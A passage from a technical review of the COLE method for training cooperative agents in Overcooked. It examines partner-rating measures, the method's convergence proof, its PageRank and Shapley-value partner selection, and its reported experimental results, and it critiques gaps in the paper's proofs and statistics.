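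### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph has a similar name but a different purpose. Its nodes are the agents in one team, and an edge connects two agents whose actions have to be considered together. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it by a formula for Q(s, a), the expected total reward when the team takes joint action a in state s:

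Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over the agents and the second over the edges. Splitting the total this way saves much computation in large teams such as wind farms. Ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions. If each agent interacts only with its neighbours in a row, there are nine edges with 36 pairs of actions each, so 324 numbers per state are enough. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) uses neural networks to learn these numbers.

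For two Overcooked players, the graph has two nodes and one edge, which holds a value for each of the 36 action pairs in the current situation. It can help a pair decide what to do next, and Li and colleagues note that researchers have used such graphs in ad hoc teamwork with changing teams. But the graph does not include the four strategies in the example, so it cannot be used to rate them as partners.

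### Elo, Nash averaging and voting

The Elo system, best known from chess, rates players by their wins, losses and draws. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)). After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. Partners who share a reward can't beat each other, so every game would count as a draw, and players who began with equal ratings would keep them.

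Nash averaging, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), has the same problem in its basic form. It starts from a table in which agent i's advantage over agent j is the negative of j's advantage over i. When agents share a reward, neither has an advantage, so every entry is zero and all the agents tie.

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a version for agents and tasks, which can treat each partner as a task. It sets up a contest in which one player picks a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other picks a mixture of partners to minimize it. Each agent's rating is its average score over the second player's mixture. Adding an exact copy of a partner doesn't change the ratings, because the two copies split the original's weight. This is an advantage over η, though *Deviation Ratings* (2025) warns that later extensions beyond zero-sum games do not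 always keep this property.

The drawback is that the ratings may depend on only a few partners. In the example, the mixture gives partners 1, 3 and 4 weights of 5/16, 7/16 and 1/4, and partner 2 a weight of zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also points out that a method unaffected by copies gives researchers no way to make an important task count for more.

That work instead rates agents by voting. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), it ranks all the agents on each task by their average scores, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. The Borda count, a simple rule of this type, also works on the preference example. A strategy's best partner gets 2 points, its second-best gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Unlike η, this gives strategy 4 credit for being every other strategy's second-best partner.

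The table shows the measures for the four strategies, with the self-play scores given above. The α-Rank figures are the shares of time that the population in one seat spends using each strategy.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the others | 7.67 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 7.33 |
| Preference centrality (low is good) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Borda count | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Elo, from equal starting ratings | equal | equal | equal | equal |
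| α-Rank, one population | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| α-Rank, one population per seat | 0.7% | 0.7% | 97.8% | 0.7% |
| Nash averaging, partners as tasks | 7.44 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The Borda count ranks the strategies in the same order as their mean scores here, but the two can disagree in other tables because the Borda count also ignores the size of the differences. Strategy 3 ranks first in one version of α-Rank and ties for first in Nash averaging only because it plays well with itself. A researcher who wants to know how agents do with strangers should therefore leave self-play out of the ratings or test the agents with a separate set of partners.

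## An objective that is reset each generation: the COLE framework

Li and colleagues designed the preference graph as part of a training method, Cooperative Open-ended Learning, or COLE. The population methods described earlier fix the partners first, then maximize an average score with them. COLE adds one strategy at a time and, after each addition, recalculates which partners the next strategy should practise with. It adapts an idea from competitive games, where the training goal changes as new opponents appear.

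### Best responses in competitive games

Self-play is the simplest open-ended method for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent learns to beat the current version of itself, and the improved version becomes the next opponent. This works if a strategy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never improves.

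Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this cycle by keeping the old strategies:

1. Play all the strategies in the population against each other and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of strategies, typically an equilibrium.
3. Train a new strategy as a best response to an opponent who draws from this mixture.
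4. Add the new strategy to the population and start again.

If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of a population with rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. Once the population has all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats this mixture, so the process stops. Older methods differ only in step 2. Fictitious play, for example, gives all past strategies equal weight.

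Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain why this counts as progress in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They define a population's gamescape as the set of all mixtures of the rows of its payoff matrix. Each row lists one strategy's results against each opponent, and a mixture of rows gives the average results of a player who chooses among those strategies at random. If each row lists results against rock, paper and scissors, the gamescape of a population with only rock is a single point. Adding paper makes it a line segment, and adding scissors makes it a triangle. A second copy of scissors leaves the triangle unchanged.

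If one population can produce every mixture that another can, it does at least as well against any third population, because it can copy the other's best mixture. No existing strategy has an advantage over the equilibrium mixture, so no combination of existing strategies does either. A best response that does have an advantage must therefore lie outside the gamescape, and adding it enlarges the gamescape. If no strategy has an advantage, the mixture is safe against every possible opponent.

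In a game with finitely many strategies, this process reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses and the equilibria are exact, but it can be slow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff table alone, there is a game with N strategies in which the process either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first.

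Their own method trains several candidates in each round. It keeps the one that leaves the population least exploitable, meaning that the best opponent in the whole game could gain the least against the population's safest mixture. The designer can find that opponent by training it, so competitive open-ended learning can check the population against outsiders. But when players share a reward, a best response to the population is a partner that works well with it, so training one does not reveal which unfamiliar partners would cause difficulty.

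### Best responses when the reward is shared

Suppose a designer uses the same four steps in the lever game, starting with a strategy that pulls the third of the nine levers worth 1 point. The best response is the same strategy, so the gamescape does not grow and the process stops with a perfect score. The result is an equilibrium, but in a shared-reward game an equilibrium offers no protection against a partner who pulls another lever.

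The convention that survives can be a poor one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn nothing if both choose 0, K points if both choose 1, and −P if they differ. A player whose partner always chooses 0 loses P by switching to 1, so best responses keep both players at 0. The pair misses out on K points, and K can be arbitrarily large.

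The outcome here depends on the mix of partners the new strategy must respond to. With K = P = 10, choosing 1 is the better response if more than a third of the partners choose 1. A training method can therefore move the population towards a minority convention by giving it enough weight, or eliminate that convention by responding to the majority.

The starting point also affects the outcome in larger games. If players with a common objective take turns making best responses, they reach a local maximum, according to *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026). *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives an example in which two players each choose a number. The best outcome is for both to choose 0, but if the first player starts at 4, the second answers with −4 and neither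 can improve alone. Letting both players change together doesn't always help. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) shows that when all members of a team use the same strategy and no small change to that shared strategy raises the score, no member can raise it by changing alone, however large the change.

Lanctot and colleagues warned that, outside two-player zero-sum games, best responses can overfit to one equilibrium. As a compromise, they gave every earlier strategy at least a small probability of being the training partner. In laser tag, a faster version of their method with ten levels of strategies cut the loss from pairing separately trained agents from 34.2% to 5.5% on the small map, and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the map where players could see the least. Training agents to respond to a mixture of strategies can make them much less dependent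 on the partner they trained with, at least in a game that is partly competitive.

### One generation of COLE

COLE follows the same loop but replaces the equilibrium with a distribution that favours difficult partners. One round of the loop is called a generation:

1. The simulator plays the newest strategy with the others and fills in the missing entries of the payoff matrix.
2. The solver turns the matrix into a probability distribution φ over the population. Strategies that cooperate badly with the rest get higher probabilities. The main version of COLE calculates φ with PageRank and the Shapley value, which the next section explains.
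3. The trainer improves the newest strategy, sₙ, by playing it with partners drawn from φ and with a copy of itself.
4. The result, sₙ₊₁, joins the population.

The trainer maximizes

J(sₙ, φ) = E[w(sₙ, p)] + α w(sₙ, sₙ)

where E is the average over partners p drawn from φ, w is the average joint score of two strategies, and α sets the weight on self-play. The first term rewards the agent for doing well with partners that are hard to work with. The second rewards it for playing well with a copy of itself, which Li and colleagues include to improve its coordination with expert partners. The second term also brings back the usual risk of self-play, since a private convention raises w(sₙ, sₙ) as much as real skill does.

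The objective is open-ended because φ changes with the population. A partner that was hard to work with in one generation may have a suitable teammate in the next, and the solver then shifts weight to other partners.

COLE's emphasis on weaknesses is the opposite of what Balduzzi and colleagues recommend for competitive games. They found that if rock, paper and scissors each train against the move that beats them, they become more alike and the gamescape shrinks. Their method trains each strategy against those it already beats or ties with, and produced stronger populations in two games about dividing resources. But they wanted a population of varied specialists, whereas COLE is meant to produce one agent that can work with everyone, so its worst partnerships matter more.

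COLE requires a newcomer's preference centrality η to be among the k lowest in the population, rather than equal to 0. In the journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues describe k as a difficult compromise, because a large k slows progress towards η = 0, while with a small k training may fail to meet the target at all.

Maximizing J is not the same as reaching this target, as the four-strategy example from the previous section shows. Strategies 1, 2 and 4 work fairly well together, and strategy 3 does badly with all of them. Suppose that φ gives the four strategies probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and compare two possible newcomers with equal self-play scores:

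| | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | Plain average | Average under φ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer A** | 11 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 0.25 |
| **Newcomer B** | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 0.75 |

Newcomer A becomes the favourite of strategies 1, 2 and 4, while newcomer B becomes the favourite only of strategy 3. Yet B scores higher on COLE's objective, J, so a trainer can maximise J perfectly and still miss the target that the theory relies on. B may well be the better choice for meeting strangers, because its worst score is 7, compared with 4 for A.

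COLE also differs from PSRO in where training starts. According to *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023), PSRO has to train every new strategy from scratch in games between teams to avoid getting stuck in a poor local optimum. COLE saves computation by continuing from the latest strategy. But consecutive strategies are then often nearly identical, and nothing ensures that the population includes a convention very different from the one it started with.

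### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues present a proof that COLE converges to a strategy with η = 0, provided that every newcomer ranks among the k most preferred strategies. They track h, the highest η among the k strategies with the lowest η. When a newcomer enters this group, it replaces the strategy with the highest η, so h is supposed to fall in every generation. Each new h is then the old one multiplied by a factor below 1, and they take the product of these factors to approach 0 over many generations.

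The theorem relies heavily on the condition on newcomers and assumes that the trainer always meets it. Neither the objective J nor the theorem gives a reason to expect this. In the experiments, each generation consisted of ten training updates, and a fixed amount of training cannot guarantee that a newcomer reaches a particular rank.

Even if this condition holds, h does not have to fall. The proof assumes that existing ratings stay the same when a new strategy is added. But each strategy has only one arrow, so arrows that move to the new strategy are lost by others, possibly by members of the leading group, whose η then rises. The number of strategies in the formula for η also grows.

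h cannot approach 0 if k is 2 or more. Fifty strategies have 50 arrows in total, so the top two cannot both receive more than 25, and at least one of them must have an η of at least 1 − 25/49, or about 0.49. For the top five, the corresponding minimum is about 0.80. As the population grows, the minimum approaches 1 − 1/k. Setting k to 1 removes this obstacle, but then every newcomer has to be the most preferred strategy in the population, a requirement that COLE relaxed because it was too hard to meet.

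The leading group as a whole does not reach η = 0, and the theorem's condition doesn't ensure that the newcomers themselves do either. Suppose the population is split into two camps with different conventions, and strategies from different camps score 0 together. Newcomers join the two camps in turn, and each is slightly better than the last, so everyone in its own camp prefers it. Once each camp has a few members, every newcomer ranks in the top two, as the theorem requires for k = 2. But in a population of 50 it receives only 24 arrows, so its η is about 0.51, and a newcomer's η never falls below 0.5 however long training continues. Each newcomer also fails completely with half of the population, which is the problem COLE is meant to solve.

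The last step of the proof has a separate gap, because a product of factors below 1 need not approach 0. For example, the factors 1 − 1/i² for i = 2, 3, 4, … have running products 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, …. The product through i = N is (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches 1/2. The proof would need a stronger condition to reach 0, such as every factor staying below 0.99.

A corollary concerns the speed of convergence. It states that the rate is Q-sublinear, which means that the ratio of each η to the one before approaches 1, so progress is eventually slower than any fixed percentage per generation. Let m_t be the number of existing strategies that do not prefer the newcomer of generation t. With t strategies in the population, η_t = m_t/(t − 1), so

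η_{t+1}/η_t = [(t − 1)/t] × [m_{t+1}/m_t]

The first factor approaches 1 as t grows. The proof assumes that the second does too, but this doesn't follow. If m_t alternates between 1 and 2, η approaches 0 while the ratio keeps switching between about 2 and 1/2. If every existing strategy prefers a newcomer, m_t is 0 and the next ratio is undefined. A ratio that approaches 1 is also not evidence that η converges to 0. If exactly one existing strategy prefers each newcomer, the ratio approaches 1, but η also approaches 1, its worst possible value.

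The conference paper's conclusion describes the end point as the optimal strategy, preferred by all others. The journal version claims only a "local best-preferred strategy", meaning one preferred within the population that training has produced. This is more accurate, but Li and colleagues kept essentially the same two proofs, so the gaps in them remain. Even a correct proof would not show how well the agent does with partners from outside that population, so the case for COLE depends on its experiments.

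### Training COLE in Overcooked

Li and colleagues trained COLE separately on each of the five standard Overcooked layouts, for 60 to 80 generations. Each generation used 480,000 steps of play, or 1,200 full games, plus the games needed to fill in the payoff matrix. Training on one layout took one to two days on a machine with two graphics cards.

To limit computation, the COLE program caps the population at 50 strategies. Above that, it removes one of the ten oldest at random. This mostly discards strategies from early in training, when agents are least skilled, although such half-trained partners were valuable in fictitious co-play. Removing a strategy can also redirect the arrows of those that remain, another change the convergence proof doesn't cover.

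The researchers checked for cooperative incompatibility by taking 50 evenly spaced checkpoints from one training run and calculating η at each stage. Most existing strategies preferred the newest one or one close to it in age. In the earlier analysis of maximum entropy training, many strategies had preferred much older partners, so COLE did better on its own test.

Part of this result could come from the way COLE builds its population. Each strategy is a slightly improved version of the one before, so newer strategies should be both more skilled and similar to their recent predecessors. An ordinary self-play run might produce a similar pattern. Comparing COLE with the checkpoints of such a run would show how much the choice of partners contributed.

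### How much self-play to include

In practice, Li and colleagues set α to 1 and controlled the balance between the two terms of J through the training data. They divided each batch into four parts, some from self-play and the rest from play with partners drawn from φ. They tested self-play-to-partner ratios of 0:4, 1:3, 2:2 and 3:1. A ratio of 4:0 would have been ordinary self-play.

When paired with a human proxy, the agents trained with the least self-play (ratios of 0:4 and 1:3) did best overall. The 1:3 agent was ahead on Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, while the 0:4 agent did better on Asymmetric Advantages. On Forced Coordination, agents from all four ratios scored about the same when averaged over both starting positions.

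The 0:4 agent played much worse with a copy of itself, even compared with agents trained by other methods. Li and colleagues suggest that learning stagnates when an agent practises only with partners who perform badly. They also describe a one-minute game in which a skilled partner was carrying a dish to collect a soup while this agent was trying to get a dish, and the two blocked each other for about 11 seconds. The partner needed another 7 seconds to reach the pots, so the failure to coordinate took up almost a third of the game. The 1:3 agent did not have this problem, and the researchers chose it as their main version.

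With the human proxy, this version averaged 146.0 points on Cramped Room, 148.8 on Asymmetric Advantages, 128.8 on Coordination Ring, 46.4 on Forced Coordination and 82.0 on Counter Circuit. It outscored self-play, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training and population-based training, in which the members of a population train with each other without any explicit pressure to differ. The averages come from five training runs per layout, and some are imprecise, such as the Forced Coordination average, which had a standard error of 16.9 points.

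COLE's advantage was clearest in the left position of Asymmetric Advantages, where it scored 142.4, compared with 155.2 from the right. The other methods scored only about a third as much from the left as from the right.

### Playing with the other methods' agents

The human proxy learned from a limited amount of data and plays at a middling level, so Li and colleagues added a test with more skilled partners. They took the best agents from COLE and the four other methods and paired each method's agents with those of every other method. They ran the test twice, once with the 0:4 version of COLE and once with the 1:3 version. The table compares each version with the highest-scoring other method in the same test.

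| Layout | COLE 0:4 | Best other method | COLE 1:3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 169.76 | 199.83 (fictitious co-play) | 212.80 | 209.83 (population-based) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 182.80 | 179.83 (maximum entropy) | 178.80 | 179.83 (maximum entropy) |
| Coordination Ring | 118.08 | 142.67 (fictitious co-play) | 166.32 | 158.83 (population-based) |
| Forced Coordination | 46.40 | 79.33 (maximum entropy) | 86.40 | 70.33 (population-based) |
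| Counter Circuit | 90.72 | 60.33 (fictitious co-play) | 105.84 | 76.67 (maximum entropy) |

The 1:3 version came first on four of the five layouts, and the 0:4 version on two. Including some self-play clearly helped with skilled partners. On Forced Coordination, it raised COLE's average from the lowest in its group to the highest.

The 1:3 version had a substantial lead over other methods on only two layouts, Counter Circuit (29 points, or about one and a half soups per game) and Forced Coordination (16 points). Li and colleagues describe COLE's scores on all four layouts as significantly higher, but the table gives no standard errors, and the lead on Cramped Room was only 3 points. They call a 4-point difference between the two versions of COLE on Asymmetric Advantages insignificant.

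The other methods' scores also raise doubts about the precision of the averages. On Counter Circuit, maximum entropy training averaged 21.33 in the group with the 0:4 version and 76.67 in the group with the 1:3 version, although only the COLE partner was supposed to have changed. If the four partners counted equally, the score with that one partner would have had to rise by about 221 points to account for the difference, which is more than twice the highest average any method achieved on this layout. On Forced Coordination, the average for maximum entropy training fell from 79.33 to 38.00. Either the scores vary a great deal between tests or the two groups differed in some other way.

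The choice of partners limits the test too. The expert partners were agents from the compared algorithms, which the same team had trained with the same underlying learning method. The test is zero-shot in the sense that no agent had practised with these particular partners, but it covers only the conventions that five training methods produced. Each method also faced a slightly different set of partners, since none played with its own agents. For example, COLE's average includes games with self-play agents, which the self-play average leaves out.

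All of these results come from one game, Overcooked. *OvercookedV2* (2025) concludes that the original game doesn't pose a meaningful challenge for zero-shot coordination and questions methods that, like COLE, have been tested only there. COLE outperformed several earlier methods in these kitchens, but a game with stronger competing conventions would better test whether its choice of partners solves the problem it was designed for.

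## Weighting partners by PageRank and the Shapley value

COLE's solver is meant to give the worst cooperators the highest probabilities in φ, the distribution that supplies the training partners. In their main version, Li and colleagues calculate φ in five steps:

1. Weighted PageRank gives each strategy a popularity score.
2. The inverse of that score, σ, measures how unpopular the strategy is.
3. σ and the payoff matrix together give a value to every subset, or coalition, of the population.
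4. The Shapley value turns the coalition values into one number per strategy.
5. The solver inverts these numbers, so that a low Shapley value becomes a high probability.

### Popularity when everyone is linked to everyone

PageRank became famous as a way to rank web pages: a page is important if important pages link to it. Weighted PageRank, which Wenpu Xing and Ali Ghorbani proposed in 2004, gives well-connected pages a larger share of what each link passes on. For a node u, the popularity score is

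σ̂(u) = (1 − d) + d Σ σ̂(v) × [I_u / Σ I_p] × [O_u / Σ O_p]

The outer sum runs over the nodes v that point to u, and the inner sums run over the nodes p that v points to. I and O are the numbers of incoming and outgoing links, and d is 0.85. Since each score depends on the others, a program starts with guessed scores and recalculates them until they converge.

This works on the web because pages differ in how many links they have. In a game graph, every strategy has a score with every other strategy, so all nodes have the same number of links and the same PageRank. With 50 strategies, each has a PageRank of about 0.153, however well it plays. σ is then a constant that cancels out later, so the first two steps don't affect the result.

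Li and colleagues say that weighted PageRank takes edge weights into account, but their formula contains only degrees, which are numbers of links. The program might replace the number of links with the sum of the scores on them. It might also count links on the preference graph, where strategies receive different numbers of arrows. The project page of Li, Zhang and colleagues links to the training code, which would show what the program does. The calculations below follow the published formulas and pseudocode, so they test the written method and not necessarily the program that produced the results.

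If total scores were used as degrees, strategies in a large population would have almost the same PageRank. With 50 strategies, one that scored nothing with anyone would have a PageRank of 0.150, an average one about 0.153, and one with twice the average score about 0.161. The formula multiplies two shares, each about 1/49, so each link passes on very little. In the preference graph, each strategy has only one outgoing link, so the differences are much larger.

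### The value of a coalition

For a coalition C, Li and colleagues define

v(C) = average of σ(i)σ(j)w(i, j)

where i and j are drawn independently from C and w(i, j) is their joint score. The same strategy can be drawn twice, so self-play scores count. If σ is 1 for everyone, v(C) is just the average score in the part of the payoff matrix that belongs to C.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members earn together. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time. Each receives the amount by which their arrival changes the group's value, and the Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival:

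SV(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over the n! orders, and P is the set of members who arrived before i.

Take three strategies that each score 10 with themselves, with w(1, 2) = 10, w(1, 3) = 4 and w(2, 3) = 6, and set σ to 1. Strategy 3 is the poor partner here. A single strategy has a value of 10. For strategies 1 and 3 together, the four entries are 10, 4, 4 and 10, so v(13) = 7. In the same way, v(12) = 10, v(23) = 8 and v(123) = 70/9, or about 7.78. An empty coalition counts as 0. The six orders give these contributions:

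| Order of arrival | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 0 | −2.22 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 0.78 | −3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 10 | −2.22 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −0.22 | 10 | −2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −3 | 0.78 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −0.22 | −2 | 10 |
| **Shapley value** | **2.76** | **3.26** | **1.76** |

Strategy 3 has the lowest Shapley value, as intended. But the largest entries are for whichever strategy joins first. It gets its full self-play score because the empty coalition is worth nothing, so these entries have nothing to do with cooperation.

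Fifty strategies have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so the solver uses Monte Carlo sampling, averaging each strategy's contributions over some randomly drawn orders. Li and colleagues say that this reduces the computation from exponential to linear, though it still takes a lot of computation. Small samples are noisy because the strategy that arrives first is credited with such a large contribution. If all 50 strategies scored 10 with everyone, about 13% of them would never arrive first in 100 sampled orders, and the solver would estimate their Shapley values as 0 instead of 0.2.

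### Turning low values into high probabilities

The solver divides the Shapley values by their total, which gives shares of 0.355, 0.419 and 0.226 in the example. It then replaces each share φ with

(1 − φ) / Σ(1 − φ)

The resulting probabilities are 0.323, 0.290 and 0.387, so the agent meets strategy 3 most often.

This inversion gets weaker as the population grows. The n shares add up to 1, so the sum in the denominator is always n − 1. If no Shapley value is negative, no partner can get a probability above 1/(n − 1). With 50 strategies the limit is 1/49, or 2.04%, compared with 2% if the solver picked partners uniformly. The formula can therefore make an easy partner rare, but it can hardly raise a difficult partner's probability above the uniform level. Under the ranking rule of maximum entropy training, with β = 1, the hardest of 50 partners would get 3.9%.

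The limit no longer applies when Shapley values are negative, which may be fairly common because a weak strategy lowers the average of nearly every coalition it joins. The effect can still be small. If 49 strategies score 10 with each other and with themselves, and a fiftieth scores 0 with every strategy, including itself, the fiftieth has a Shapley value of about −1.27 and a probability of 2.3%.

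The training objective may widen these differences slightly. The pseudocode draws partners from φ and then also multiplies each score by φ(p), so taken literally, a partner's weight is proportional to the square of its probability. In the three-strategy case, the weights become 0.31, 0.25 and 0.44. Squaring 50 nearly equal probabilities changes their relative weights very little.

The pseudocode lists "the size of negative population" as an input but never uses it, which suggests that the program may do more than the pseudocode shows. The input could be left over from a step that restricts training to the worst cooperators. The limit of 1/49 would not apply to a program that includes such a step.

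### A good self-play score can hide a bad partner

If strategy 3's self-play score rises from 10 to 15 and nothing else changes, it is still as bad a partner for the others as before. But its Shapley value rises from 1.76 to 4.03, and its probability falls from 0.387 to 0.258, the lowest of the three. A strategy with an excellent private convention can show the same pattern, scoring high with itself and low with others, and COLE was designed to find this kind of partner.

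The problem persists in a large population. With 50 strategies and σ = 1, one extra point in self-play raises a strategy's Shapley value 28% as much as one extra point with each of the 49 others. In a plain average of the strategy's row, it would count about 2% as much, because self-play is one of 50 scores.

Adding PageRank can make this worse. An unpopular strategy has a larger σ, and v(C) multiplies its self-play score by σ². This gives the strategy more credit for playing well with itself, which raises its Shapley value and lowers its chance of selection. The table shows the results of applying four readings of the published method to the original example, where all self-play scores are 10.

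| Reading of σ | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, as with plain degrees | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.387 |
| 1/PageRank, using total scores with others as degrees | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.237 |
| 1 − PageRank, using the same degrees | 0.338 | 0.325 | 0.338 |
| 1/PageRank, using the preference graph | 1.09 | 1.08 | −1.17 |

The second reading reverses the intended order, but only because v(C) includes self-play. If the average covered only pairs of different strategies, strategy 3 would again have the lowest Shapley value. The third reading makes the solver almost indifferent. The last row doesn't contain probabilities, so a program that used the preference graph would need a further step.

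### A bonus for rarely used partners

Li and colleagues also wanted to stop the agent from training with the same few bad cooperators all the time. They add a bonus to each strategy's probability:

φ̂(u) = φ(u) + c √(ΣN) / (1 + N(u))

N(u) is the number of times the agent has used partner u, ΣN is the total for all partners, and the constant c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus comes from upper-confidence-bound methods, which favour rarely tried options. Those methods usually pick the option with the highest total score, whereas COLE rescales the total scores to add up to 1 and uses them as sampling probabilities.

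Li and colleagues don't report c, but the bonus could easily outweigh the solver's output. Suppose that c is 0.01, φ is uniform, and a new partner joins 49 others that the agent has used 100 times each. The new partner has a 35% chance of being drawn next. After ten uses, its chance is still 6%, three times the uniform share. A newcomer to COLE's population is the latest version of the agent itself, so the bonus would at first produce something close to self-play.

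### What the axioms mean for strategies that never form a team

Lloyd Shapley justified his formula with a small set of axioms, and proved that no other rule satisfies them all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, use three:

- **Efficiency:** the members' shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** two members who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares.
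- **Additivity:** if two games are added together, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

A fourth axiom, that a member who never contributes receives nothing, is already built into the way they represent games. The proof doesn't require a group's value to rise when somebody joins, so the Shapley value is also well defined in COLE, although the axioms mean something different there.

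In an ordinary team, efficiency ensures that the members divide exactly what they earned together. COLE's 50 strategies are alternatives that play only two at a time, so they never earn anything as a group, and v of the whole population is an average over such pairs. Splitting 7.78 points among three strategies therefore doesn't correspond to any payment or joint result. A strategy's contribution shows how the average of a table would change if somebody deleted the strategy's row and column, not what would happen if it left a team.

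Averages also need not satisfy superadditivity, the standard assumption that two separate groups can earn at least as much together as they do apart. In the example, strategies 1 and 2 are worth 10 each, so superadditivity would require the pair to be worth at least 20, but it is worth only 10. Adding strategy 3 lowers the value to 7.78. Shapley values can reasonably be negative in such a game, so a solver that turns them into probabilities has to allow for this.

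Symmetry ensures that two identical strategies get the same probability, but copies can still change the other strategies' ratings. If we add an exact copy of strategy 3 to the example, with σ = 1, strategy 3 and its copy each have a probability of 0.25, and strategy 1 becomes the most likely partner at 0.264. Strategy 1 now has two poor partners instead of one, while strategy 3 has gained a perfect one. Successive COLE strategies are near-copies, so an old strategy can look like a poor cooperator just because training has since produced many strategies of another kind.

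Additivity would let a designer add up ratings from different starting positions or kitchens. The Shapley step is additive when σ is fixed, but the solver as a whole is not, because it divides by the total. Additivity also fails if σ depends on the scores.

The Shapley value may still be a useful heuristic, but its axioms do not guarantee that weighting partners by it produces a good mixture for training. Only experiments can test that, as with other selection rules such as regret, which the next section covers.

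### Removing parts of the solver

Li and colleagues tested versions of COLE without PageRank and without the exploration bonus. They trained each version five times and paired the agents with the human proxy in the five Overcooked kitchens. They report the results in a chart and in words, but don't give the averages.

They report that the full version did clearly better on Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and about the same on Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. They also write that PageRank made an especially noticeable difference on Asymmetric Advantages, where the reduced versions did badly from one starting position. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the gain from that position disappears when the positions are averaged.

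The benefit of PageRank is surprising if the program uses the full game graph, where σ is constant or nearly constant. The program may build the graph differently, or the benefit may partly reflect variation between training runs.

They also compared the Shapley solver with a simpler reward solver, which rates strategy i by its weighted total score:

φᵢ = Σ σ(i)σ(j)w(i, j)

The sum runs over all j in the population, and the other steps are the same. With σ = 1, the reward solver gives the three example strategies probabilities of 0.329, 0.314 and 0.357. This is the same order as under the Shapley solver, but the probabilities are closer together. The reward solver is also less sensitive to self-play scores. When strategy 3's self-play score rises to 15, its probability falls only from 0.357 to 0.333.

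The two solvers give different probabilities only because v(C) is divided by the size of the coalition. Li and colleagues describe the version without PageRank as dividing the coalition's total by n², but they don't say whether n is the size of the coalition or of the population. If n is the population size, each strategy's Shapley value is its row total divided by n², and the two solvers give the same probabilities.

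The agents trained with the two solvers got different scores with the human proxy. Li and colleagues call the figures after the ± signs standard errors.

| Layout | Shapley solver | Reward solver |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 146.0 ± 8.3 | 133.2 ± 14.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 148.8 ± 27.3 | 157.6 ± 26.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 128.8 ± 18.1 | 98.4 ± 19.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 46.4 ± 16.9 | 24.4 ± 20.6 |
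| Counter Circuit | 82.0 ± 9.8 | 57.6 ± 11.8 |

The reported errors appear to be standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual runs and not the uncertainty of the average. If they were standard errors, none of the five differences would be convincing, since even the 24.4-point gap on Counter Circuit would be only 1.6 times its standard error. On Coordination Ring, for example, the Shapley solver scored 116.0 from the left, with a reported error of 17.53, and 141.6 from the right, with an error of 4.80. Treating these errors as standard deviations and pooling the two groups of five runs gives √[(17.53² + 4.80²)/2 + 12.8²] = 18.14, exactly the error reported for the average. The other layouts fit the same pattern. The error of 16.9 points on Forced Coordination, which the previous section gave as a standard error, is therefore probably a standard deviation too.

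On this reading, the standard errors for each starting position are about half the printed figures. The Shapley solver's lead is then more than twice its standard error from both positions on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. On Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, the lead is between 1.5 and 2 times its standard error, and on Asymmetric Advantages there is no clear difference. This is decent evidence that the Shapley solver did better in the two ring-shaped kitchens, but it does not support Li and colleagues' claim that the solver was significantly better everywhere except Asymmetric Advantages.

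The reward solver's ratings cannot be negative, so with 50 strategies its printed formula never gives a partner a probability above 1/49. Apart from the exploration bonus, it samples almost uniformly. If the Shapley solver also followed the pseudocode, its probabilities would often be nearly uniform too, and a gap of 30 points on Coordination Ring would be hard to explain. A version of COLE that picks partners uniformly, with everything else unchanged, would show how much either solver contributes. Neither ablation does this, because both keep the Shapley value.

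### Shapley values in real teams

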